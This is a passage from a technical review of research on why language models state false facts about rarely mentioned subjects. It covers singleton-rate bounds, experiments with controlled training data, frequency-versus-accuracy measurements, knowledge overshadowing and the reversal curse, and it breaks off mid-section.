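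That share is calculated over distinct facts, however, while the bounds are calculated over mentions. The singleton rate falls as the corpus grows, but it can fall very slowly. Suppose the list of facts is endless and the fact at rank i has a frequency proportional to 1/i¹·¹. In a large corpus, about 91 per cent of the distinct facts are then singletons, whatever its size. The singleton rate falls roughly in proportion to N⁻⁰·⁰⁹, so a corpus ten times as large would still have 81 per cent of the original rate. For a closed list, such as the birthdays of a fixed group of people, the rate would eventually approach zero.

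Developers also create singletons when they remove duplicates from a corpus. If two websites carry the same obituary and the developers keep one copy, a birthday that appeared twice now appears once. This makes the estimate harder to use, because the remaining text is no longer a set of independent draws. Removing all repetition from the ten statements above would leave six singletons and raise the singleton rate from 30 to 100 per cent, although the six missing people would still account for 30 per cent of the source. The distortion is smaller in practice because developers delete copied documents but usually keep separate pages that state the same fact in different words.

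The theory predicts few errors on facts that the source repeats often. If a fact appears ten times on average in corpora of a given size, the chance that one such corpus lacks it is about 1 in 22,000. Such facts therefore contribute almost nothing to the missing mass. This fits Kalai and colleagues' observation that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

Kalai and Vempala expect most book and article titles to appear several times in the training data, since even a paper that nobody cites is listed on its authors' CVs and in several indexes. Yet models have often invented references, including the legal cases that led a court to fine a group of lawyers $5,000 in 2023. The missing mass doesn't explain these errors well, and the researchers suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Under their theory, repetition removes only one reason for errors, so a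 model may still get repeated facts wrong.

### Experiments with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the predicted relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by building datasets whose singleton rate they could set. The journal version, published in February 2026, names two reviewers, A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, whose initials and employers match those of Kalai and Vempala.

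The simplest experiments used facts about films from the IMDb database. Each fact listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. The researchers repeated each fact a number of times drawn from a long-tailed distribution, then sampled 10,000 training statements. By changing the shape of the distribution, they could produce anything from heavy repetition to almost none. They trained bigram models, which predict each entry only from the one before it, and had each model generate 10,000 statements. A generated statement counted as a hallucination if it was not in the full set of true facts.

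The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Besides missing facts, limited context caused errors. A bigram model can name an actor and a co-star and then continue with a film that the co-star made with somebody else, because it no longer takes the actor into account. Models that used more of the preceding text memorised more and hallucinated less. The error rate therefore depends on the model as well as the singleton rate.

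Miao and Kearns then tested transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. They generated 10,000 artificial biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer, and used four sentence templates to vary the wording. They fine-tuned T5-Small, T5-Large, GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large on samples with singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. They measured hallucination in freely generated biographies and accuracy in completing prompts such as a person's name followed by "birthday is". At lower singleton rates, the models learned faster, hallucinated less and completed prompts more accurately.

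In a further experiment, the researchers kept the sample fixed and deliberately made the model miscalibrated. They first trained T5-Small normally on a sample with a singleton rate of 27.65 per cent. For the last third of training, they repeated a randomly chosen 5 per cent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, while the hallucination rate fell by about 40 per cent. Accuracy on prompted completions remained near its earlier level, whereas it kept improving slowly in the run without repetition.

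The best time to repeat examples depended on the architecture. In the T5 models, repeating them at the start of training left the final hallucination rate unchanged. In both GPT-2 models, repetition at the start lowered the rate by 8 to 10 per cent, and repetition at the end raised it. Repeating examples at both stages brought no improvement in any of the four models. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from how the two designs process text, but they did not test this. The GPT-2 result is more relevant to current language models, most of which share GPT-2's decoder-only design, but the effect there was much smaller.

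Miao and Kearns attribute the fall in hallucination to the model shifting probability towards statements in which it is very confident. A model that keeps returning to a few hundred well-learned biographies makes fewer false statements when the prompt leaves the subject open. Repeating those biographies in training teaches it nothing about people missing from its data, so it would not help a user who asks about one of them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts too often.

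They also propose repeating only the singletons in future work, arguing that these are "precisely the facts most vulnerable to hallucination" in Kalai and Vempala's framework. The proposal is reasonable, since a network's predictions may well be less certain for facts that appear only once in its training data. But that is an assumption about how networks learn and doesn't follow from the bound.

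All four transformers are small, with fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on the biographies after pretraining on ordinary text. The fine-tuning used the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the results are relevant to base models. However, nobody has run the equivalent test by pretraining a large model from scratch on a corpus with a controlled singleton rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites the work as showing that new material in the training set drives hallucination, as Kalai and Vempala predicted. Miao and Kearns's results support the direction of the predicted effect but are much weaker evidence for its size, because the strength of the relationship varied considerably between models and they decided to treat the bound as a guide.

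### Models that go beyond their training data

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model cannot avoid hallucination altogether just by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements not in its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, every hallucination is an innovation, since the training data contain only true statements. Conversely, Das and Srivastava prove that a model that innovates at all hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

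Let K be the largest number of true statements that the source could contain, and |U| the number of possible statements absent from the training data. With probability at least 1 − γ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(γ|U|)).

Suppose there are at most 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, and the model assigns 10 per cent of its probability to unseen statements. Then, at 99 per cent confidence, its hallucination rate is at least 9 per cent.

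The proof assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Almost all unseen statements are then false, so a model that spreads its probability over many of them gives most of it to falsehoods. A model that puts all its probability on one unseen statement has almost certainly picked a false one, like the earlier model that settled on one guessed birthday. A model can avoid the problem by answering "I don't know", provided that this answer occurs in its training data and so isn't itself an unseen statement.

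Das and Srivastava's lower bound on hallucination doesn't weaken as the number of documents grows. Kalai and Vempala's bound does, and eventually becomes useless, unless the source is assumed to produce all unseen factoids equally often on average. More data can still help by reducing how often the model has to innovate, but any innovation that remains is as risky as before.

A "fact" in these theorems is a statement that the source can produce. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true statement that could never come from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination. This definition makes the result less surprising. It also makes the result a poor description of arithmetic, where a model can produce new, correct statements by following a rule.

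In the paper's modest experiments, the researchers used artificial biographies from Miao and Kearns to train n-gram models, which predict each entry from the previous one to four entries. Every new biography these models produced was false, so the innovation and hallucination rates were equal. The researchers had expected this because nothing in the data would help a model guess a real person's details. The models with longer contexts rarely innovated and mostly repeated their training data.

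A second test used 2,350 customer reviews and n-gram models with up to six words of context. One human and four language models judged the generated texts, and the share they rejected closely followed the innovation rate. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, so the rejection rate does not measure how often a fluent model gets a fact such as a date wrong.

### Whether unseen claims are equally likely to be true

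All these bounds assume in some form that the training data give no hint about which unseen claims are true, but real data often do. For example, a model can learn from other people's names that someone called Giuseppe Rossi is more likely to come from Italy than from Norway. Kalai and Vempala give the example of people who eat the same lunch in the same place every day. If there are many such "predictable eaters", a model could learn their habits and might hallucinate less than the bound suggests.

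They allow for some predictability by assuming that no unseen claim is more than r times as likely to be true as the average one. Das and Srivastava show that their own bound still holds with K replaced by rK. The bound allows more predictability when there are more false claims. In the example with 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, the guarantee disappears at r = 10. With a trillion unseen statements, it would be only a tenth weaker at r = 1,000,000.

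If a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, the chance that a sampled answer is right equals the sum of the squares of those probabilities. Suppose that names like Giuseppe Rossi's indicate the right country 80 per cent of the time, and that the other 20 per cent is divided among many countries. A sampled answer is then wrong about 36 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most likely country is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If 20 per cent of the questions are about unseen people, those questions add about 7 percentage points to the overall error rate when the model samples its answers, or 4 when it always chooses the most likely country. The bound for arbitrary facts would lead us to expect nearly 20.

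Partial knowledge helps much less when many answers remain. A model that knows the month of somebody's birth still has about 30 dates to choose from and will be wrong 97 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent without knowing the month. The question-and-answer version of the theorem covers this case because each question can have its own set of possible answers, as long as those that remain are equally likely. The assumption is therefore reasonable for birthdays, identification numbers and exact titles, but doubtful for nationalities, native languages and occupations.

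The artificial biographies can't show how much this matters, because Miao and Kearns drew each person's details at random from lists, so a name gave no clue to a hometown. Neither they nor Das and Srivastava measured r in natural text. For partly predictable facts, the singleton rate is better understood as an upper limit on the errors that missing facts force a calibrated model to make than as an estimate of how many it will make.

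## How often models err on rare facts

The bounds on missing facts hold even for an ideal model that remembers everything it has read once, but real base models often get facts wrong that appear ten or even a hundred times in their training text. To measure this, researchers need a set of questions and, what is harder to get, an estimate of how often each answer appears in the training text.

### The first measurements

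In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections. To find the documents, they ran 2.1 terabytes of training text through software that links names to encyclopaedia entries, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

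Researchers tested two families of base models whose training text is public: GPT-Neo, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 560 million to 176 billion. Each prompt included four worked examples, and the models answered by greedy decoding. On TriviaQA, the largest BLOOM model answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when ten training documents mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 did.

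These counts are rough. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, and only 33 per cent of those documents contained enough information to answer the question. Of ten matching documents, then, perhaps three or four state the fact. The researchers also dropped every question with no matching document, because a zero probably meant that the software had missed a name. Their results therefore don't cover facts missing from the corpus, which are the facts that the singleton bound depends on.

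The count had to be of documents that contained both names. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents mentioning just one name no longer correlated with accuracy. A corpus can contain thousands of pages about a poet but almost none that include his birthplace.

Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used a measure that was easier to obtain, the monthly page views of the Wikipedia article about each question's subject. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions of 16 kinds, such as who directed a film. Eight of the ten models they tested were base models from the GPT-Neo and OPT families. The other two were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

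On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15 and 16 per cent right, and the strongest GPT-3 model got 19 per cent. Across all the questions, the larger of these GPT-Neo models got 25 per cent right and GPT-3 got 35 per cent, so the bigger models gained mostly on popular subjects. Correctness correlated more strongly with the logarithm of page views for the strongest GPT-3 model (about 0.4) than for the smallest GPT-Neo model (about 0.1).

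Questions about countries were an exception. Accuracy on them was high and had no visible relation to page views, because models could often guess the country from a name. Colours are also partly predictable, and models often gave the most common answer, such as red.

### Counting in open corpora

Counting has since become much easier. Infini-gram, a public search index, returns how many times an exact sequence of tokens occurs in a corpus, usually within a fraction of a second. It covers the pretraining text of Pythia and OLMo 2, two families of open models.

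*Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains why counts of how often a fact appears in pretraining data can be too low. The search matches exact token sequences, so it misses copies of a sentence that have a curly quotation mark or a different line break, as well as the same fact stated in other words. The OLMo 2 index also leaves out a short final stage of pretraining on a separate mixture of text. A count of zero may be an error, because an offline index also returns nothing.

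In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained their own base models so they knew exactly what text each one had seen. The eight models used four architectures, had 172 to 432 million parameters, and were trained on about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The researchers then counted the sentences that mention both the subject of a fact and its answer, allowing for alternative names. In the multiple-choice test, each model assigned a probability to a complete sentence for each possible answer, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", and the most probable sentence counted as its answer.

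The models got 26 to 33 per cent of the facts right when fewer than 1,024 sentences matched, and 79 to 89 per cent when more did. The researchers also fitted a curve to the answers. Rewritten for errors, it is

error rate = 0.88 / (1 + x)^α,

where x is the number of matching sentences and α measures how quickly a model learns from additional ones. The lowest α was 0.084, for the smaller GPT-2 model, and the highest was 0.120, for the larger LLaMA model. The table gives the error rates that the curve implies for these two.

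| Matching sentences | Smaller GPT-2 | Larger LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 83% | 81% |
| 10 | 72% | 66% |
| 100 | 60% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 38% |

On this curve, increasing the number of sentences tenfold removes only about a quarter of the better model's errors. But the curve overestimates the error rate for very frequent facts. The larger LLaMA model got 15 per cent of the facts with at least 1,024 matches wrong, while the formula predicts an error rate of 22 per cent even at 100,000 matches. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the table is a better guide to the shape of the relationship than to a large model's error rate.

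In *MemoReason* (2026), researchers replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a post-trained model, fell on questions about the documents. The fall had no clear relation to how often the original names occur in the training mixture (r = −0.10, 95 per cent interval −0.25 to 0.03). This is weak evidence against an effect of frequency on recall, because the model could read the answers in the document. The researchers also averaged counts of single names, the kind of measure that had failed for rare facts in Kandpal and colleagues' work.

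### Authors of scientific papers

Researchers can't count how often a fact appears in secret training text, so they need a substitute. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, used citations. They gave three post-trained models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the titles and years of 9,108 papers from eight scientific fields and asked for the authors.

The researchers checked citation count as a substitute on 6,048 papers by searching two open corpora for each paper's title together with its first author's name. The corpora were OLMo 2's and RedPajama, a public reproduction of the text used to train LLaMA. The average count was close to zero for papers with up to four citations and generally rose with the number of citations. An open corpus is a reasonable guide to a closed one, at least for ranking facts by how often they appear. When Kandpal and colleagues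 compared their document counts for TriviaQA across five corpora, the rank correlations were between 0.87 and 0.97.

Zhong and colleagues scored each answer by the share of all names, true and generated combined, that appeared in only one of the two lists. This error rate exceeded 98 per cent for papers with at most two citations. For the most cited papers, it was 36 per cent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The share of generated names that were false also fell as citations rose.

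The relationship remained when the researchers controlled for author count, title length, year and field. Each doubling of citations lowered the odds of an error by 34 to 36 per cent. For a paper with a 90 per cent error rate, one doubling would lower the rate to about 85 per cent.

The prompt required a list of names, so these rates would probably have been lower if the models had been allowed to decline. The citation counts date from September 2025 and may include some citations newer than the models' training text.

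The models also seemed to follow the usual form of an author list. They gave an average of 2.5 names for papers with a single author, 2.3 of them false. When GPT-4o got at least one author right, it missed the first author in 42 per cent of cases and the tenth in 71 per cent. Citations such as "Smith et al." name only the first author, which may explain part of this difference.

In another test, GPT-4o had to choose the correct author list from four options. For papers with at most two citations, it scored 79 per cent after a correction for guessing, although it could name almost none of the authors without the options. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the errors come mainly from the model failing to retrieve knowledge it has. They may be right, but choosing from four lists requires much less knowledge than producing one. Suppose a model gives the correct list a probability of 1 per cent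 and each of 9,900 other lists 0.01 per cent. It would always choose the correct list from four, but 99 per cent of the lists it sampled freely would be wrong.

When the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author, the score fell but stayed well above chance. So GPT-4o had probably relied partly on associations between researchers and their collaborators or fields.

The researchers looked for a signal of a paper's prominence inside two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. A linear predictor using a model's internal activity just before it began to answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of citations, compared with 13 per cent for a predictor using only the title. When the researchers suppressed this signal, the models made more errors about papers they had otherwise attributed correctly.

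### Concepts that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested how models respond to invented names. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those without an exact match in Dolma, an open corpus of more than two trillion tokens. They counted any response other than an abstention as a hallucination.

They then compared the invented concepts with rare real ones, which had at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, which had at least 500. All eight models in this comparison were post-trained, including OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data was Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.32 with the rate on common ones.

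Jung and Gonen propose invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. The correlation between abstention rates on the two supports using invented concepts to compare how readily models abstain. It doesn't give an error rate for rare facts, because a response about a real concept can be correct. The correlation could also be high even if models abstain much more often on invented concepts than on rare ones.

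Across all the invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B gave an answer in 7 per cent of cases and Gemma 3 12B in 73 per cent. If none of these concepts appeared in either model's training text, missing evidence alone can't explain the difference. The wording of the question also mattered. Six models treated an invented concept as real 16 per cent of the time when asked whether it existed, but 33 per cent of the time when asked what it meant. Each model had already gone through post-training, so we can't infer from these figures how often its base version would answer.

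### Medical codes and the wrong kind of frequency

One result appears to contradict the link between frequency and error. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, asked three post-trained models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2) for the identification codes of medical concepts in the SNOMED CT catalogue. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of hallucinated codes was −0.04, which is statistically significant but explains less than 0.2 per cent of the variation.

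To get the frequencies, the researchers ran a commercial program over 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and counted how often it identified each concept. They didn't use pretraining text or the test set. A doctor who mentions high blood pressure in a summary writes the words, not the SNOMED number, so these counts don't show how often a model's training text links the two. We would need to know that, because a model must have learned the link to give the right code.

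Many of the phrases with the most hallucinated codes were abbreviations from routine blood tests, such as MCV, the average volume of red blood cells. Hospital notes contain these abbreviations constantly, but web pages that give their SNOMED codes may be rare, so the codes may seldom appear in the training text.

Born and colleagues also define hallucination narrowly, counting only codes that don't exist in the March 2025 US edition of the catalogue. A real code for the wrong disease is therefore an error but not a hallucination. When the models received the exact phrases to code, 14 to 19 per cent of their codes didn't exist, while 55 to 70 per cent of their answers were wrong in total. A weak correlation between frequency and nonexistent codes doesn't show how frequency affects the other errors.

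Noise may have weakened the correlation further. At least half of the concepts occur no more than twice in the annotated summaries, so their hallucination rates depend on very few outputs. The models did produce slightly more non-existent codes for more specific concepts (r = 0.09). Born and colleagues suggest that training text covers general concepts better, which would fit the other studies, but they didn't count the codes in any corpus. The result is good evidence against using hospital notes to predict these errors, but provides little evidence about frequency in pretraining text.

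### Experiments that change the training data

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether more mentions cause fewer errors, which correlations can't show. They trained a base model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, an English web corpus. They selected 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any selected question, and retrained the model from scratch. The deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus.

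The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that had originally had many matching documents, but the two differed little on questions with few, because the first had done poorly on those as well. The second model also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, but this doesn't easily explain why the loss was concentrated in the frequent facts. The experiment compares training on all the matching documents with training on none, so it doesn't show how much a model gains from, say, a fifth mention of a fact.

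*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* describes an experiment that varied the share of singletons instead. The researchers fine-tuned two post-trained models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose the formula of a material with given properties. They grouped materials by the elements they contain, so water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same group. A singleton was a group with exactly one training example. The share of singletons ranged between 0 and 100 per cent across the training sets.

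With more singletons, both models more often found the exact formula of a material added to the database after the training data were collected. The researchers call these successes discoveries, and they saw the same trend in a second task, editing DNA sequences. When they tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same version of the database as the training data, a higher singleton rate led to more discoveries and more false formulas.

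Kalai and Vempala's theory predicts the increase in false formulas. To account for the discoveries, the researchers relax the theory's assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true, by adding a set of more plausible candidates. If the candidates a model proposes have a 50 per cent chance of being true, it produces one falsehood per discovery on average. If the chance is 10 per cent, it produces nine.

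Training sets with more singletons also tend to contain more distinct groups. To separate the two effects, the researchers built sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 groups, and discoveries still increased with the singleton rate. The trend disappeared when they trained on the same examples three or five times, which also made calibration worse at high singleton rates. The models were fine-tuned chat models working on a task with learnable patterns, so the experiment supports the theory's general mechanism but can't be used to estimate how often a base model gets a birthday wrong.

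### What else differs between famous and obscure subjects

Confusing questions probably don't explain why models err on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues examined human answers to Natural Questions and found that people were most accurate on the questions with the fewest matching documents. The people could read the relevant text, so this wasn't a test of memory.

Famous people and things also tend to have more names. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked models for the same fact using different names for its subject, taken from Wikipedia's redirect pages. Pythia-12B, a base model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on PopQA questions, changing the name changed whether the answer was right in 24 per cent of pairs.

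The researchers tested 13 models, including base versions of Pythia and OLMo 2. For OLMo 2, they used checkpoints from before the final pretraining stage, which had been trained only on the corpus where the researchers counted names. Accuracy was higher when the name in the question was frequent, and often higher still when the subject was also frequent under its other names. A model can therefore apply some of what it learned under one name to questions that use another, and counting a single name will underestimate how much of the training text was about the subject.

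The effect of wording is harder to separate from that of frequency. Many pages about a famous person state her birthday in different sentences and mostly agree on the date, while the only page about an obscure person may give his birthday once, in an unusual phrase. The famous person's pages also contain related facts that could help a model guess the date. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, they removed the repetition, the varied wording and the related facts together. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the number of mentions fixed and change only how the text states the fact.

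## Where the plausible wrong answer comes from

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, but each was a real date in the requested format. A base model that lacks a fact seldom produces nonsense, because it has learned what answers to such questions look like. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no information about her might continue with "Portland".

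### One sentence, token by token

A city name nearly always follows the words "was born in the city of", so a model that has learned this gives almost all its probability to cities, with more going to those that most often appear as birthplaces. The person's name also helps narrow the choice by hinting at a country.

Suppose that London and Shanghai each account for 2 per cent of the birthplaces in the corpus and Portland for 1 per cent. Names of this kind are three times as common among people born in London as in the corpus overall, five times as common among those born in Portland, and a hundredth as common among those born in Shanghai. By Bayes' rule, multiplying each city's share by its factor gives the probability that someone with such a name was born there, which is 6 per cent for London, 5 per cent for Portland and 0.02 per cent for Shanghai. A model with only this information reaches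 its lowest loss by using these probabilities. "Portland" therefore looks plausible, but it is wrong for 95 per cent of people with such names.

Real networks seem to combine the evidence in a similar way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes separate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Relation heads respond to words such as "plays the sport of" and raise the scores of many possible sports. Subject heads respond to the name and raise the scores of things connected with that person. The network adds these scores, which has the effect of multiplying probabilities.

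Subject heads can also retrieve attributes that don't answer the question. Cheang and colleagues use the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago", which is also a city and so fits the prompt. If the network's total score for Chicago is one unit higher than for Honolulu, Chicago is 2.7 times as probable.

A model has less to retrieve about an unfamiliar name. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) reports that internal signals at the last token of a name indicate whether the model can recall facts about that film, city, song or player. The signal for an unknown name suppresses the attention heads that normally extract attributes. If the answer should be a city, the wording of the question still makes a city name likely, so a base model can continue with a common one.

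### General patterns before individual facts

A model learns what kind of answer fits before it learns which answer is correct for a particular person. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this process in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and current city. Training included about 32 biographies of each person, with varied wording and sentence order. The researchers then tested the model on wordings that hadn't appeared in that person's training biographies.

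The model first learned how the answers were distributed. There were 800 possible birthplaces, for instance, so a model that has learned the list but nothing about individuals has a loss of log 800, or 6.68, when predicting a birthplace. The loss quickly fell to the level expected of such a model and stayed there for a long time. During this plateau, the model could have written fluent biographies in which nearly every detail was false. It began to connect people with their own details only after the plateau.

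The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. One possible reason is that a model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details belong to that person. The network was also changing during the plateau, even though its predictions weren't improving. The researchers trained a new model and made it use the attention patterns of an earlier one. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau, but it learned more slowly with patterns from very early in training than with untrained ones. The researchers think the early patterns slowed learning because a model at first attends to the words that indicate the type of answer and neglects the person's name.

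The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues ranked the people and made the person at rank i appear with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so that everyone appears equally often when α = 0 and a larger α favours a few. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. Frequent biographies probably help the network build its recall mechanism, which it can then use for everyone else. But rare people appear less often, so their details take longer to learn after the plateau. Training on a subset of people first and then on everyone gave both a shorter plateau and faster learning afterwards. Repeating some people's biographies can therefore help a model learn about others, an effect that counting the mentions of each fact doesn't capture.

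The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The best it could do for them was to spread its probability as it had on the plateau, but its loss on them rose above the plateau level soon after it began to learn individual facts. As in the birthday example, concentrating probability on guesses raises the loss, so the model had become overconfident about these people. It was still less confident about them than about people in the training data, so lower confidence was a partial sign that it was guessing.

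This result seems to conflict with evidence that base models are well calibrated on short factual questions. One explanation may be that the model had seen almost everyone in the data after the first few thousand of its 16,000 training steps, so the loss no longer penalised overconfidence about people it had not seen. A web corpus, by contrast, keeps introducing new names. However, Zucchet and colleagues report that adding people gradually made no significant difference, so this explanation may be wrong or incomplete.

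### When a frequent association displaces a rare one

A model can also give a wrong answer when its training data contain the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, call it "knowledge overshadowing" when a common association displaces a rarer one that shares much of its wording. In one of their examples, a model was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and answered Kim Jong Un, which fits "famous" and "North Korea" but not "singer".

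One of their training sets has questions about where six invented events happened. The answer is Dubai for five of them and Istanbul for the sixth. After training, models tended to answer Dubai for all six. A model that ignored the descriptions of the events would reach its lowest loss by giving Dubai a probability of 5/6. Greedy decoding would then always get the Istanbul event wrong. Ignoring the descriptions adds an average of 0.45 to the loss per example when the ratio is 5 to 1, but only 0.06 when it is 100 to 1. A model can therefore predict such data well while getting the rare case wrong.

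To measure the effect, the researchers trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. They divided the rate at which the common answer appeared in response to the rare prompt by the rate at which it appeared, correctly, in response to the common prompt. They fitted this relative hallucination rate R with

R(P) = α·log(P/P_c),

where P is how many times more often the common association occurs in the data, and α and P_c are constants. (This α is unrelated to the exponent above.) Going from 5:1 to 10:1 thus adds as much to R as going from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose with the logarithm of the model's size and with the logarithm of the prompt's length relative to the part that distinguishes the two cases. A single word such as "singer" is easier to displace in a long prompt than in a short one.

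Zhang and colleagues then used the fitted curves to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on sentences about times, places and other subjects. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0 per cent of the actual rate, so a typical prediction for an actual rate of 50 per cent would be 46 or 54. This is good evidence for the relationship in small, controlled datasets. The relationship can't hold for every ratio, because an error rate can't exceed 100 per cent, and the researchers tested only ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. The result for model size is harder to interpret because the models came from several families and differed in more than size.

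The evidence from natural pretraining text is weaker. When the researchers asked OLMo-7B for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in its training corpus and none of female ones, so missing evidence explains the error as well as displacement does. When asked for black scientists, the model also named white ones, although the corpus had about 15,000 mentions of black scientists and 121,000 of others. This result fits displacement better, but it is one of only a few chosen examples.

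Another experiment suggests that displaced answers can remain in the model. Zhang and colleagues compared the model's predictions with and without the neglected word and favoured answers that the word made more probable. On their questions about when events happened, this raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy from 41 to 65 per cent without further training.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model may also fail to use a fact when a question reverses the order in which the corpus states it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this the Reversal Curse. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), they fine-tuned models on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they gave a model the description and had it supply the name, the correct name was no more probable than random words.

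The training objective helps to explain why. When the name comes first, the log-probability of the statement is

log p(name) + log p(description | name).

Training on this sentence improves the prediction of the description from the name, but the loss contains no term for predicting the name from the description. A person who reads the sentence can easily infer the reverse, but a network has to learn it as a separate association, and the training data may contain no text that teaches it. The prompt "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is" still makes a person's name likely to come next, so the model can supply a plausible one.

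*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse (2023)* traces much of the problem to next-token prediction. The researchers compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text. After training on statements that gave the description before the name, GLM reached about 80 per cent accuracy on tests that gave the name first, while Llama scored 0. Changing Llama's training objective raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

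Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, report that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to the long-tailed distribution of facts, since a corpus may state a famous fact in both orders but a rare one in only one. When they trained models on reversed text as well as ordinary text, keeping names intact, the models did much better on reversed questions. Researchers who count documents containing both a question's subject and its answer can therefore overestimate how much useful evidence a model has seen. Ten documents that all give the director's name before the film may do little to help a model answer a question that starts with the film.

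### Three meanings of confidence

When people call a wrong answer confident, they may mean that it has a high probability, that repeated answers agree, or that its wording is assertive. The table shows how much these can differ. The probability for the unknown woman comes from treating 365 dates as equally likely, and the other two are invented for illustration.

| Printed statement | Probability of the answer | Chance that two samples agree | True? |
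|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown woman "was born on 14 March" | 0.003 | 0.3% | Almost certainly not |
| Albert Einstein "was born on 14 March" | 0.99 | 98% | Yes |
| Barack Obama "was born in Chicago" | 0.80 | 66% | No |

The chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. For Obama, the assumed probabilities are 0.80 for Chicago, 0.15 for Honolulu and 0.05 spread over many other cities. Agreement is informative only if the model samples its answers, since greedy decoding repeats the same one. Researchers often group samples by meaning and calculate how widely the probability is spread over the groups, which is called semantic entropy. It is low when most samples mean the same thing, whether or not they are true.

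All three statements sound equally certain. Biographies usually state dates and places without qualification, and a base model reproduces this style whether it gave the date a probability of 0.003 or 0.99. If someone asks a model how sure it is, the reply is also generated text and may not match the probability of the answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) notes that such self-reports are often unreliable.

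### Wrong answers with high probability

Even a calibrated model gets about a fifth of the answers wrong when it gives them a probability of 0.80. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, built datasets that produce such errors. They trained small GPT-2-like models on invented biographies in which a detail, such as a birthplace, was determined by surname with probability ρ and was otherwise random.

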